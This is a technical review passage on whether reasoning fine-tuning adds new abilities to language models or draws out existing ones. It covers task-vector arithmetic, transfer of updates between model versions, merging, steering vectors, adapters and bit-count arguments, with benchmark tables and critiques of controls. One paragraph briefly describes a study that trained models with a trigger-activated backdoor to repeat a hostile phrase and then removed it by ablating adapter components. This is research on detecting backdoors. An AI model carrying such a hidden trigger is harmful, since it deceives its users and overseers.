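Zbeeb, Hammoud and Ghanem (2025), in *Reasoning Vectors*, applied task arithmetic to reasoning. They took two public Qwen2.5 models that others had trained on the GSM8K word problems, one by SFT and one by the reinforcement learning algorithm GRPO. They defined the reasoning vector as θ_GRPO − θ_SFT, expecting the subtraction to cancel what both models had learned from the data and leave what reinforcement learning had contributed. They added this vector, without scaling it, to the 1.5-billion- and 7-billion-weight versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct.

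| Score (%) | 1.5B: start | + vector | + vector and prompt | 7B: start | + vector | + vector and prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 45.1 | 47.7 | 50.0 | 55.3 | 58.9 | 60.3 |
| HumanEval | 54.9 | 57.1 | 59.2 | 76.8 | 79.3 | 80.5 |
| HumanEval+ | 51.2 | 51.7 | 54.3 | 71.3 | 74.5 | 75.0 |
| SciQ | 25.6 | 27.1 | 27.2 | 39.6 | 38.1 | 41.3 |
| BigBenchHard | 6.7 | 16.9 | 19.0 | 27.3 | 28.2 | 28.7 |

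(The prompt is "Think step by step". SciQ is a science quiz, and BigBenchHard here means five puzzle tasks.)

The paper's headline gains come from using the vector and the prompt together. On GSM8K, the vector alone adds 2.6 points to the smaller model's score and 3.6 to the larger one's. The paper doesn't report scores for the unmodified models with the prompt, so the rest of the gain may come from the prompt alone. Every score is from a single run. With 1,319 problems in the GSM8K test, chance can easily shift a comparison by a point or two, and the 2.2-point gain on HumanEval amounts to about four problems.

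The starting scores are also implausibly low. Morris and colleagues measured 76% and 88% on GSM8K for the same 7B model that scores 55.3% here. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) measured 58.8% for the 1.5B model and 79.8% for a 3B model. SciQ has four options per question, so the smaller model's 25.6% is about what guessing would give. Three of the five BigBenchHard tasks are multiple-choice. Guessing on those three and getting nothing right on the other two would average about 11%, but the smaller model scored 6.7%. A model that does worse than guessing is probably giving many answers in a form that the scoring program can't read. The jump to 16.9%, the largest in the table, may therefore come mostly from a change in answer format.

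Gan and Isola's experiment suggests how large formatting effects can be. They made 3,000 copies of the 3B model, added random noise to the weights of each, kept the 50 that did best on some training problems, and had them vote on each answer. The vote reached 86.7% on GSM8K. By their count, 19.0 points came from problems the original model had solved but presented in the wrong format, and 12.3 points from problems it had got wrong. That would mean the original model scored only about 56% with the strict checker, compared with the 79.8% reported elsewhere in the paper. A rise from 55% to 60% could easily come from formatting.

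Zbeeb and colleagues' strongest argument is that subtracting the vector from the 1.5B model lowered its GSM8K score to 33.4%, a drop of almost 12 points. The drop shows that the vector affects performance, but not that it encodes reasoning. If adding the vector makes answers easier for the checker to parse, subtracting it could make them harder to parse. The paper also prints one solution from each modified model. The one it presents as correct mistakenly counts portfolio invitations from a pool of 360 applicants, although only 240 were eligible.

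Some of the drop may also come from general damage to the model. Ilharco and colleagues checked for this with random vectors, but Zbeeb and colleagues report no such control. *Suppression Sticks, Locality Is Fragile* (2026) describes one for models that control robots. Subtracting a task's update reduced success on that task to 0%, while a random change of the same size reduced it by about a quarter. The direction of the change mattered most, but its size alone did some harm. Adding the same update to the already trained model reduced success to 50%, so addition also did damage.

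The gains also need a control, because random changes can raise scores. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) reports trying 300 random weight changes per model and finding some that improved GSM8K scores on held-out problems in 12 of 18 models. In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026), adding random numbers to a model's output scores produced similar gains without changing the weights. Both methods select the best of many attempts, so a single random vector probably wouldn't match the Qwen result. But these results show that a weight change can improve a benchmark score without containing anything learned about reasoning.

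It is also unclear what the subtraction cancels. Zbeeb and colleagues describe the two models in some places as separate branches and in others as successive stages of training. If they were separate branches from the same starting model θ₀, then

θ_GRPO − θ_SFT = (θ_GRPO − θ₀) − (θ_SFT − θ₀)

so adding the vector also subtracts the whole supervised update. Part of the gain could then come from moving the model away from the terse style of GSM8K's worked solutions. *Knowledge is Not Enough* (2026) criticises the method on similar grounds and instead uses only the change that reinforcement learning makes on top of a supervised model.

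### Moving updates between model versions

Experiments with successive versions of a model give larger and clearer gains. In *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025) exchanged the updates of Llama 3.0 8B and Llama 3.1 8B. Each update is the difference between a model's instruction-tuned and pretrained weights.

| Score (%) | GSM8K | MATH | GPQA | MMLU | IFEval |
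|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.0, pretrained only | 55.6 | 17.3 | 22.3 | 66.7 | 34.5 |
| with its own update | 81.1 | 28.8 | 31.5 | 64.9 | 76.6 |
| with the 3.1 update | 82.8 | 44.7 | 25.9 | 70.0 | 76.6 |
| Llama 3.1, pretrained only | 56.6 | 19.3 | 21.9 | 66.8 | 36.4 |
| with its own update | 86.5 | 50.3 | 31.3 | 72.9 | 80.5 |
| with the 3.0 update | 79.8 | 29.9 | 32.6 | 65.1 | 83.3 |

(MMLU tests general knowledge and IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions.)

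The MATH scores depend far more on the update than on the model that receives it. Both pretrained-only models score under 20%. With the 3.0 update both score just under 30%, and with the 3.1 update they reach 44.7% and 50.3%. The 3.1 update raises Llama 3.0's score much more than the model's own fine-tuning did. The scores are equally compatible with two explanations. Llama 3.0 may already have had mathematical ability that its own fine-tuning failed to elicit, or the 3.1 update may contain mathematics that its developers taught the model during fine-tuning.

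*ParamΔ for Direct Weight Mixing* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) did the same with the 70-billion-weight versions. Llama 3.1 with the 3.0 update reached about 95% of the official instruction-tuned model's average performance. This compares total scores, and some of the gains are clearly due to answer format. The pretrained-only 70B model scored 1.3% on GSM8K, compared with 50.0% for the 8B model, and adding the update raised its score to 92.3%. The larger model can't really be that much worse at arithmetic, so most of the 91-point gain must come from giving answers in the expected form.

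To find out when transfer fails, Lin and colleagues used OLMo 2 7B, whose developers published checkpoints from throughout pretraining. They took three checkpoints from the main stage, after 300,000, 600,000 and 929,000 steps, and two from a second stage with more scientific and mathematical text, after 6,000 and 12,000 steps. They fine-tuned all five on the same 220,000 mathematics examples and tested each update on the other four checkpoints.

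| GSM8K score (%) | Checkpoint 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 13.2 | 19.4 | 24.4 | 64.5 | 65.5 |
| Update from 1 | – | 26.6 | 32.0 | 27.5 | 19.6 |
| Update from 2 | 19.0 | – | 39.8 | 25.9 | 17.3 |
| Update from 3 | 14.3 | 25.0 | – | 68.6 | 70.3 |
| Update from 4 | 11.8 | 18.0 | 22.6 | – | 77.1 |
| Update from 5 | 11.9 | 16.0 | 24.0 | 72.9 | – |
| Own fine-tuning | 45.1 | 50.7 | 60.4 | 75.7 | 75.5 |

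Some transfers make the recipient model much worse. For example, adding checkpoint 1's update to checkpoint 5 lowers its score from 65.5% to 19.6%, although further fine-tuning then raises it to 78.6%. Lin and colleagues conclude that transfer works best when the models are close together in weight space and the recipient is already strong.

The results for checkpoints 3, 4 and 5 offer some evidence of elicitation. Checkpoint 4 is 6,000 training steps from each of its neighbours, yet its update raises checkpoint 5's score by 11.6 points and lowers checkpoint 3's by 1.8. The second stage of pretraining had raised the GSM8K score from 24.4% to 64.5%, and checkpoint 3 had not gone through that stage, so checkpoint 4's update may help a model use mathematics learned there. Fine-tuning raises checkpoint 3's score by 36 points, but adding the same update to checkpoint 4 raises its score by only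 4, as expected if fine-tuning mostly taught checkpoint 3 what checkpoint 4 had already learned in the second stage.

The distance between the source's weights and the recipient's could also produce this pattern. The number of training steps is a poor measure of how far weights move, and the change of data at the start of the second stage may have moved them a long way. A cleaner test would compare two recipients at equal distances from the source, one with the ability and one without.

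### Vision-language and diffusion models

Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, are usually built on a language model, so reasoning updates can be added to their language part. In *Bring Reason to Vision*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) merged reasoning models into vision-language models and reported that reasoning improved without training. They found that perception depends mostly on the early layers and reasoning on the middle and late ones, which may be why a merge can improve reasoning without ruining perception. However, *FRISM* (2026) finds that existing methods usually improve reasoning but make perception worse.

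Ji, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer of RL Updates for Visual Reasoning*, ran the controls that are missing from the Qwen experiment. A merge usually moves the recipient's language weights partway towards those of a reasoning model, which mixes the effect of reinforcement learning with any earlier differences between the two. Ji and colleagues separate them:

R − V = (B − V) + (R − B)

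V is the vision-language model, B is the language model before reinforcement learning and R is the same language model afterwards. Of the differences B − V and R − B, only R − B comes from reinforcement learning. The researchers trained R on mathematics problems without images, split R − B into its singular directions and tried different parts of it, rescaling each to the size of the full update. Every modified model in the table received 5% of B − V plus 5% of the update listed for it.

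| Update added to Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | MathVista (%) | MathVerse (%) | MMStar (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 75.0 | 42.0 | 54.8 |
| None (B − V only) | 74.7 | 41.5 | 54.1 |
| Full reinforcement learning update | 76.7 | 45.3 | 55.9 |
| Strongest direction in each matrix | 81.0 | 52.0 | 59.7 |
| Weakest direction in each matrix | 73.1 | 39.6 | 52.3 |
| Random directions, average of ten runs | 74.1 | 40.9 | 53.1 |

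The random directions made the model slightly worse, so disturbing the weights doesn't by itself explain the gain. Answer format is also unlikely to explain it, because the scoring program failed to extract an answer from the unmodified model on only five of the 1,000 MathVista problems. The model with the strongest direction solved 83 problems that the model with the full update got wrong. Of those 83 errors, 65 were ordinary mistakes of reasoning or perception rather than repetition, cut-off answers or unreadable output.

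The gains were smaller on other models. On Idefics2-8B, the strongest direction added 2.2 points on MathVista and 0.3 on another visual mathematics test, and lowered the MMStar score by 0.1.

Surprisingly, adding just 5% of the rescaled update raised the MathVista score from 75.0% to 79.2%, even without B − V. Reinforcement learning updates are often so small that bf16 rounding hides most of their changes, and it should hide far more when the updates are reduced twentyfold. Ji and colleagues worked in bf16, so an independent replication would be valuable.

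Updates can also transfer between models that generate text differently. Diffusion language models start with masked text and fill it in over several rounds, not necessarily from left to right. Developers often make one by converting an ordinary language model, which can take hundreds of billions of tokens of further training. Qin, Abdelraheem and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Diffusion Language Models with Autoregressive Post-Training Weights*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Dream-7B, a diffusion model converted from it, on the same 100,000 mathematics examples. Adding Qwen's update to Dream recovered much of the gain from training Dream directly. They repeated the experiment for code, and in some cases the transplant did better than direct training. Adding the update that turns the pretrained Qwen2.5-7B into its instruction-tuned version raised Dream's score on MATH-500 by 19.4 points.

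The mathematics updates from training the ordinary model and from training Dream had a cosine similarity of only 0.009. Yet they changed Dream's internal representations in much more similar ways, and this similarity was well above what Qin and colleagues found with randomised vectors. So mathematical reasoning does not correspond to a single direction in weight space, even for closely related models.

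Updates that several papers call "nearly orthogonal" can still overlap slightly. Two random vectors with seven billion entries typically have a cosine similarity of about 1/√(7 × 10⁹), or 0.00001, and a value of 0.009 is hundreds of times larger. Nearly orthogonal updates can also interfere with each other. *RAIN-Merging* (2026) reports that the updates for reasoning and instruction-following are nearly orthogonal, yet a model that combines them may fail to write the marker that ends its chain of thought.

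### Merging long and short reasoners

Many recent merges have a more practical aim, which is to shorten a reasoning model's answers without making them less accurate. *Data-Free Layer-Adaptive Merging via Fisher Information for Long-to-Short Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes combining a model such as Qwen2.5-Math with a long-form reasoner derived from DeepSeek R1:

θ_merged = θ₀ + α(θ_reasoner − θ₀), with α between 0 and 1

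Setting α = 0 gives the original model, and α = 1 gives the reasoner. The paper notes that the two models are far apart, which weakens the assumption that performance changes smoothly along the line between them. Later methods vary α by layer (*Low-Rank Hierarchical Merging for Efficient Long-to-Short Reasoning*, 2026) or by question (*QA-Merging*, 2026).

These merges provide little evidence about whether the original model could already reason. When the reasoning model was fine-tuned from θ₀, the formula only scales down that model's own update. If supervised training on R1's solutions taught the model something new, 70% of the update may still contain it.

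Merging a reasoner into a model with a different speciality is closer to a true transfer of reasoning. *Adapting Language-Specific LLMs to a Reasoning Model in One Day* (2025) does this with language-specific models, and *ReasonAny* (2026) does it with models specialised in particular fields. *Each Prompt Matters* (2025) reports a merge at the scale of hundreds of billions of parameters. The developers wanted a long-form reasoner for online shopping but lacked the computing power to train one, so they merged a general reasoner with their shopping model. The result depended heavily on how much weight they gave the reasoner.

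### Models with different pretraining

Models pretrained separately are harder to combine because their units don't correspond. Kawamoto, Endo and Kera (2025), in *Cross-Model Transfer of Task Vectors via Few-Shot Orthogonal Alignment*, tried it with two image models that had the same architecture but different training images. Adding updates from one to the other did nothing, with average accuracy on eight classification tasks going from 51.8% to 51.5%. They then rotated each update before adding it:

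ΔW_target = Uᵀ ΔW_source U

U is an orthogonal matrix, so it changes the update's directions but preserves its size and rank. Kawamoto and colleagues trained U on 100 labelled images per task, and average accuracy rose to 71.9%. But fine-tuning the target model on the same images gave 72.9%. U has hundreds of thousands of parameters per matrix at this model's width, and training it on labelled examples is a kind of fine-tuning, so the transplanted update may have contributed little. Training U on a random update of the same size would show how much the source model's update contributes.

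Other methods need less data or none. *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release* (2025) describes reordering the units of one model to match those of another, without data. *Gradient-Sign Masking for Task Vector Transport Across Pre-Trained Models* (2025) uses gradients from a few examples to filter the update. This closes only part of the gap to full fine-tuning. *Bilinear Coordinate Alignment for Training-Free Task-Vector Transfer* (2026) extends transfer to models of different widths.

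Park and Cho (2026), in *Platonic Task Arithmetic*, avoid the mismatch by transferring changes in image-text similarity instead of weights. They work with models that place images and text in a shared space, and record how fine-tuning changes the similarity between a set of images and a set of class names. These changes form a table with one row per image and one column per class name, whatever the model's architecture. They then solve for a change to another model's last layer that reproduces the table.

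Park and Cho tested eight image-classification tasks across six model families, and some models that match audio with text. Tables from different models fine-tuned on the same task had an average cosine similarity of 0.47, compared with 0.23 for the same model fine-tuned on different tasks. When they transferred two tasks from two other models at once, accuracy rose by 18.1 and 11.6 points, which was 80% and 74% of the gain from the recipient's own tables.

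Park and Cho's results suggest that different models learn a task in similar ways, but the transfer works much like teaching, since the recipient model gets a description of how a trained model's behaviour changed on particular images and adjusts to match it. Neither Park and Cho nor Kawamoto and colleagues tested anything like long-form reasoning, so their results don't establish that a reasoning update can move between separately pretrained language models.

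### Transplanting knowledge

A task vector has one number for every weight in the model, so it has room to store new information as well as activate abilities the model already has. Adding it to the starting model reproduces the fine-tuned model exactly, including anything learned during fine-tuning. If a developer fine-tunes a model on the name of an invented city's mayor, the vector must contain that name in some form, because the starting model could not have learned it earlier. If a closely related model can then give the mayor's name after the vector is added, the name came from the vector rather than from that model's earlier training.

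Real updates can also carry specialised knowledge. Cao and colleagues took the update from a version of Llama 3 that other developers had fine-tuned on medicine and added it to Llama 3.1. On medical tests, the result did about as well as the original medical model and much better than the ordinary instruction-tuned Llama 3. *KSOD* (2025) adds what it calls a knowledge vector to a model to supply missing knowledge. *Time is Encoded in the Weights of Finetuned Language Models* (2023) describes updates from fine-tuning on text from a single year or month, which developers can add and subtract like any other task vector.

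It is less clear whether an added update can teach a model a language. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.0 8B Instruct on about 15,000 examples each in Malagasy, Sinhala and Turkish, then added the updates to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. On a translated version of MMLU, the score rose from 27.6% to 32.3% in Malagasy and from 27.7% to 43.2% in Turkish, but fell from 33.0% to 32.3% in Sinhala. The update may have taught the model some Turkish. It may instead have helped the model answer in the required form, using Turkish it learned in pretraining, since the starting score was close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

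New knowledge can also be in the recipient instead of the update. Cao and colleagues recommend continuing to pretrain a model on text from a specialised field and then adding an existing instruction-tuning update, so that the model can use what it has learned without another round of fine-tuning. If θ is the original pretrained model, the result is θ + Δ_knowledge + Δ_instructions. Both updates are added in the same way, although Δ_knowledge supplies facts and Δ_instructions mostly shapes how the model responds.

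## What small reasoning updates do inside the model

Adding an update to another model shows that the update works there, but not whether it uses something the model already had. Measuring the update's size can't show this either, so researchers have to examine what the update does while the model runs. They have done this for few models so far, and mostly for mathematics, but in some of their experiments, fine-tuning reused mechanisms from the starting model.

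### One number per matrix and token

Ward and colleagues built their rank-1 adapter, which recovered most of the gain from full fine-tuning, partly as a measurement tool. For an input x, it adds (a·x)b to a matrix's output. The vectors a and b are fixed after training, so only the single number a·x varies from token to token. Qwen2.5-32B has 64 layers with seven adapted matrices each, so 448 numbers describe everything the adapter does at a given token.

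At higher ranks, an adapter's readings are not unique. A rank-2 adapter adds (a₁·x)b₁ + (a₂·x)b₂, which equals ((a₁ + a₂)·x)b₁ + (a₂·x)(b₂ − b₁). Both expressions describe the same adapter but give different readings, and nothing in training favours either one. Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery*, state the general rule that, for any invertible matrix M, replacing B with BM⁻¹ and A with MA leaves the product BA unchanged. At rank 1, M is a number, so it can only rescale the reading or flip its sign.

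To learn what the 448 numbers respond to, Ward and colleagues collected the 64 passages in the training traces where each number was largest and had a language model describe what the passages had in common. In hand-picked examples, one number responds to the word "Wait", another to single-letter variables and exponents, and a third to the numerals in the names of molecules. The language model found a single clear meaning for only 22% of the numbers, about the same share as for ordinary neurons in the starting model's feed-forward layers. Compared with those neurons, the adapter's numbers respond more often to answers, problem instructions, mathematical symbols and phrases typical of reasoning.

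Ward and colleagues got clearer results with a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rebuild its input from a few active features at a time. Theirs used roughly 2,000 features to rebuild the 448 numbers, and the language model classified 62% of these features as having one clear meaning. They include features for hesitation words such as "Hmm", the word "is" used as an equals sign, and the formula for the volume of a sphere.

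Labels based on a feature's strongest examples can seem more accurate than they are. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) tested such labels on features from a related method. A model using the labels to detect where a feature was active scored 0.82 to 0.84 on the strongest examples but only 0.69 to 0.73 on randomly chosen ones. Guessing would score 0.5 on either set.

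### Removing and amplifying the adapter's parts

Ward and colleagues also switched off parts of the adapter and measured how much the model's next-token predictions changed. By this measure, the most important components were in layers 44, 45, 46 and 62, and in the gate, one of the three feed-forward matrices. The adapter still beat the starting model on the three benchmarks without any of its attention components, but without its feed-forward components it did badly on all three and fell below the starting model on one. This agrees with Thinking Machines' finding that feed-forward adapters outperform attention-only adapters of similar size. However, the components were trained together, so some of the damage may come from using the attention components without the feed-forward ones.

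Removing a component shows whether it matters, but not whether its label describes what it does. To test the labels, Ward and colleagues tried steering, which means adding a chosen direction to a model's activations (the numbers it computes at each token) while it writes. If a component labelled "hesitation" causes hesitation, amplifying its direction should make the model hesitate more. The results were inconclusive. The directions had a noticeable effect only at more than 50 times their normal strength, and the model then tended to backtrack and write "Wait".

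This tendency is poor evidence that the directions encode backtracking. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) found in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* that even random noise made "Wait" more frequent in a different model. The labels therefore describe the text on which a component is active, but its effect on the model's reasoning remains unknown. The adapter may work through many small changes that each have little effect.

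Causal tests on adapters can succeed for behaviour with a simpler signature than long-form reasoning. Masiak and colleagues trained models to repeat a fixed hostile phrase whenever a trigger appeared, using an adapter that keeps only a few components active at each token. Removing the components they had identified stopped the behaviour on at least 99.9% of new triggered prompts.

### Backtracking before and after fine-tuning

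Steering has worked better with directions taken from a model's activations than with those taken from adapter weights. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, studied three models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's solutions. They averaged the activations around passages where a model backtracked and subtracted the average over all the solutions. Adding the resulting vector made the model backtrack more on new tasks, and subtracting it had the opposite effect. They did the same for expressing uncertainty and testing examples. But all these vectors came from fine-tuned models, so the experiment could not show whether the directions existed before fine-tuning.

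Ward, Lin and colleagues looked for the backtracking direction in the base model, Llama-3.1-8B, which has only been pretrained. They recorded its activations as it processed solutions written by its fine-tuned version, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. The most useful activations came 8 to 13 tokens before the backtracking, usually around the beginning of the preceding sentence. They computed one steering vector from these activations and another from the fine-tuned model's activations on the same text.

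The two vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.74, and both made the fine-tuned model backtrack to a similar degree. Neither made the starting model backtrack. The starting model's vector had a much larger effect than several controls, including random noise and vectors for other kinds of reasoning step. It didn't work by directly raising the probability of words like "wait" and "but".

So the starting model already had a representation that the fine-tuned model uses to decide when to backtrack, but it did not have the full ability, because fine-tuning still had to connect that representation to the behaviour. Similarly, a person may notice that a calculation looks wrong without having learned to stop and redo it. The direction is only part of the mechanism, since it was active throughout the text and the model sometimes backtracked without it.

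Other evidence suggests that fine-tuning also adds features. *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns* (2025) compares a model before and after reasoning fine-tuning. Both versions shared most features, but many of those that raise or lower the probability of "wait" existed only in the fine-tuned one.

### Steering an unmodified model

Steering can bring out a model's existing ability to reason without fine-tuning, at least for short step-by-step solutions. In *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*, He, Xiong and colleagues (2026) told Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer GSM8K problems directly, and it scored 24.5%. Amplifying a reasoning-related feature at the first generated token raised this to 73.3%, close to the 79.3% it reached when asked to reason step by step. On GPQA, steering made almost no difference (28.7% before and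 28.2% after). The steered GSM8K solutions averaged only 83 tokens, so steering produced the short reasoning that a simple prompt also elicits, not the long chains of thought that reasoning fine-tuning produces.

Fixed vectors seem to help less in models that have only been pretrained. *Eliciting Chain-of-Thought in Base LLMs via Gradient-Based Representation Optimization* (2025) reports that they gave marginal gains on almost all tasks, and that optimising the activations themselves worked better.

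Reinforcement learning can also train steering vectors while all the model's weights stay frozen. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) matched full fine-tuning on standard mathematics tests this way, and takes the result as support for the view that reinforcement learning amplifies existing skills. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) then trained a vector in one layer at a time to see how the gain arose. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a vector in the last layer closed more than half of the gap to full fine-tuning, mostly by making the model begin its answer with "To". Putting "To" at the start of the answer, with no training, gave about three quarters of the vector's gain, which works out to over a third of what full fine-tuning added.

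This is a modest form of elicitation. You could not tell from a benchmark score alone that so much of the gain came from the opening word. The last-layer effect was weaker in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and vectors in earlier layers of both models worked differently. In Qwen's second-to-last layer, for example, the vector acted mainly through the feed-forward part and favoured words such as "calculations" over "solution", which may keep the model from finishing too early.

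### A hybrid of the starting model and the reasoner

In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tested whether a base model, which has only been pretrained, can carry out the individual steps of long-form reasoning if something else determines when it takes them. They sorted the sentences in a reasoning model's solutions into 5 to 15 categories, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal, and trained one steering vector per category for the base model. They then combined the two models into a hybrid, which wrote the next token directly if both models predicted the same one. Otherwise, the reasoning model's activations selected a category, and the base model wrote the token with that category's vector added.

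The table shows the pairs of matching size, plus QwQ, which had both kinds of training.

| MATH500 score (%) | Starting model | Hybrid | Reasoning model | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, reinforcement learning | 39.1 | 55.2 | 58.6 | 83% |
| 1.5B, SFT on R1's solutions | 66.5 | 68.1 | 93.4 | 6% |
| 32B, reinforcement learning | 61.1 | 81.8 | 95.8 | 60% |
| 32B, SFT on R1's solutions | 61.0 | 66.4 | 97.5 | 15% |
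| 32B, SFT then reinforcement learning (QwQ) | 60.9 | 66.3 | 98.3 | 14% |

Across three mathematics tests, the hybrid recovered about 76% of the gain for the four models trained by reinforcement learning, but only 11% for the four trained by SFT. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use steps it can already perform, while SFT on another model's solutions teaches it new ones.

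Their controls support the result for reinforcement learning. In the two pairs they tested, choosing categories at random cut the recovered share from about 77% to between 20% and 28%. Random vectors of the same size made the hybrid worse than the starting model. In the models trained with reinforcement learning, steering affected only 5% to 12% of tokens, and so few vectors could hardly store the solutions.

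Still, the hybrid depends on a fully trained reasoning model to detect each disagreement and select the next kind of step, and doing this may be a large part of the ability. The starting scores also look too low. Qwen2.5-32B scored below Qwen2.5-7B on both GSM8K and MATH500, so something other than mathematical ability probably lowered its scores. Steering may have helped by fixing that problem.

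The low figures for SFT are harder to interpret because they could mean the method failed to find suitable vectors, as Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge. The reasoning models' scores may also be inflated, since Wang and colleagues measured 82.6% on MATH500 for the same 1.5B model that scores 93.4% here. But using the lower figure would raise that model's recovered share only from 6% to 10%.

The contrast complicates the usual interpretation of the rank-1 adapter, which also learned from R1's solutions. If this kind of training teaches new reasoning steps, a rank-1 update may be able to store them. However, DeepSeek trained its models on 800,000 samples, while Ward and colleagues used 1,000 and started from an instruction-tuned model. Running the hybrid test on their adapter would show which case it resembles.

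### What large-scale distillation changes

Hu, Ward and colleagues studied the 7B model that DeepSeek trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. (This is Nathan Hu, not the Hu who developed LoRA.) When they put back the starting model's feed-forward weights but kept the fine-tuned attention weights, the model showed little sign of long-form reasoning. They then trained a sparse add-on for each layer to imitate the missing feed-forward change. The add-ons restored the long answers and typically 50% to 90% of the accuracy gain.

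A language model sorted a sample of the add-ons' features by the text that activated them. About 48% looked like general language features, 37% responded to technical content in mathematics, science and code, and only 8.6% concerned reasoning behaviour such as revisiting an assumption. Hu and colleagues suggest that the training may have taught the model more about these subjects than about how to reason. The count is weak evidence for this, because a few features can matter more than thousands of others, and a feature that responds to algebra may change how the model uses algebra it already knew.

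They traced hesitation words such as "wait" to 2.4% of the features, about 5,600. Removing these features from the add-ons shortened answers by more than half without lowering accuracy on three of the four tests. Removing them from the fine-tuned model also shortened answers but lowered accuracy slightly. Hesitation, the most recognisable habit of reasoning models, therefore contributes fairly little to their scores. Li and colleagues found much the same when they deleted sentences with such words from the training traces.

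*Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (2026) argues that fine-tuning reorganises the whole course of a solution, not just individual steps. It models reasoning as a series of switches between hidden states, and finds more distinct patterns of switching after fine-tuning in models of 1.5 to 32 billion weights. Transplanting these patterns into the starting models improved their results on hard problems, so the starting models could use the guidance when given it, as in the hybrid experiment.

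### A tiny adapter for following chains

The most detailed evidence of reuse comes from a much simpler task than competition mathematics. Jin, Deng and Wang (2026), in *Transformers Stop Thinking Too Early, and a Tiny LoRA Fixes It*, gave models short programs like this one:

```
K = apple
M = river
B = K
T = M
D = B
R = T
print(D)
```

The model must name the output immediately, without writing any reasoning. Here D refers to B, B to K, and K is "apple", so the chain has three lines. Thirteen pretrained-only models from four families could reliably follow chains of only 1.4 to 3.6 lines, where "reliably" means at least 80% of the time. (The fractions come from interpolating between tested lengths.)

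Jin and colleagues froze Qwen3-8B and trained a rank-8 adapter with 65,537 parameters at the input to a single layer. On two-chain programs with 24 lines per chain, accuracy rose from 15.5% to 99%, although the training chains had at most 20 lines. An adapter trained on longer programs reached 50 lines. Ouro-1.4B, which runs its layers several times in a loop, reached 60 lines after four loops and at least 160 after eight.

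Part of the rise from 15.5% comes from learning the answer format. A model that had learned only to name one of the two possible words would score about 50%. When Jin and colleagues trained the same kind of adapter at layer 26 instead of layer 14, it scored 54.5% at 24 lines, so it had learned what an answer looks like but not how to find the right one. The rest of the improvement, from about half to nearly all correct, requires following the chain.

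Only the model's frozen attention heads can move information between lines, so the adapter, which processes each token separately, can't follow the chain alone. Jin and colleagues tested at each layer which lines' activations revealed the chain they belonged to. In the unmodified model, this information got no further than the fourth line. With the adapter, it kept moving from line to line through the middle layers and had reached all sixteen lines of the test programs by layer 22.

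In layers 14 to 22, blocking each line's attention to the line it refers to reduced accuracy to chance on chains of six to twelve lines. The same block in layers 23 to 29 barely reduced accuracy. Removing ten frozen heads that read the preceding line of a chain lowered accuracy on another version of the task from 89% to 53%, while removing ten random heads from the same layers left it at 83%. In Ouro, an adapter active only in the first loop was enough for the unmodified later loops to continue to about 25 lines.

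As a further control, Jin and colleagues trained identical adapters on early versions of OLMo-3-7B. The adapted model could follow about 1.5 lines after 21 billion tokens of pretraining, about 10 after 84 billion, and about 24 after 336 billion. Without an adapter, all three versions stayed below two. The adapter's success therefore depended on something the model had acquired in pretraining that its ordinary answers did not reveal. An adapter that had learned the whole task by itself should have worked about equally well on all three versions.

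This is strong evidence that the adapter uses mechanisms already in the model, but some of the behaviour is new. Several Ouro heads that read far up the chain with the adapter read no further than one line back without it. The adapter was also trained on about 19,000 example programs and was less accurate on arrangements it had not seen, scoring 58% on 16-line programs with three chains. The starting model could follow a single link but almost never combined many, which resembles Qu's composition-limited case.

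The same approach helped with ordinary text. On MuSiQue, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, a separately trained adapter at layer 6 of Qwen3-8B raised the score from 52.9% to 64.3%, while one at layer 30 did not help. Training an adapter on questions that need only one fact didn't help either, so the gain probably isn't just due to answer format. Jin and colleagues did not trace the mechanism on these questions. The adapted models still answered without a written chain of thought.

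## Does the size of an update limit what it can add?

Researchers have traced the inner workings of only a few reasoning updates, so many arguments for elicitation rely on size instead. In full, the argument is:

1. The weight update is small.
2. A small update can hold only a few bits of information.
3. The ability to reason takes many bits.
4. So most of the ability must already have been in the starting model.

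The argument that a small update can't add much is fairly convincing for an update of thirteen numbers, which holds very little information. But most updates that researchers call small can hold a lot of new information, and some new abilities take very few bits.

### Counting the bits

If an update takes n bits to write down, training can only choose among 2ⁿ modified models. The table gives n for several updates that are small by some measure.

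| Update | Numbers that change | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Thirteen parameters in bf16 | 13 | 208 |
| 3,984 parameters, each rounded to one of five values | up to 3,984 | 3,426 to 7,987 |
| Rank-1 adapter for an eight-billion-weight model, in bf16 | 3 million | 48 million |
| Changes to 5% of seven billion weights | 350 million | about 2 billion for their positions alone |

The TinyLoRA update of Morris and colleagues has thirteen parameters, and the one-kilobyte updates of Zhu and colleagues (the group that includes Alur and Kang) have 3,984 each.

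The sparse update can take the most bits because its description has to specify which weights changed. If a share p of N weights changed, listing their positions takes up to N × H(p) bits, where

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

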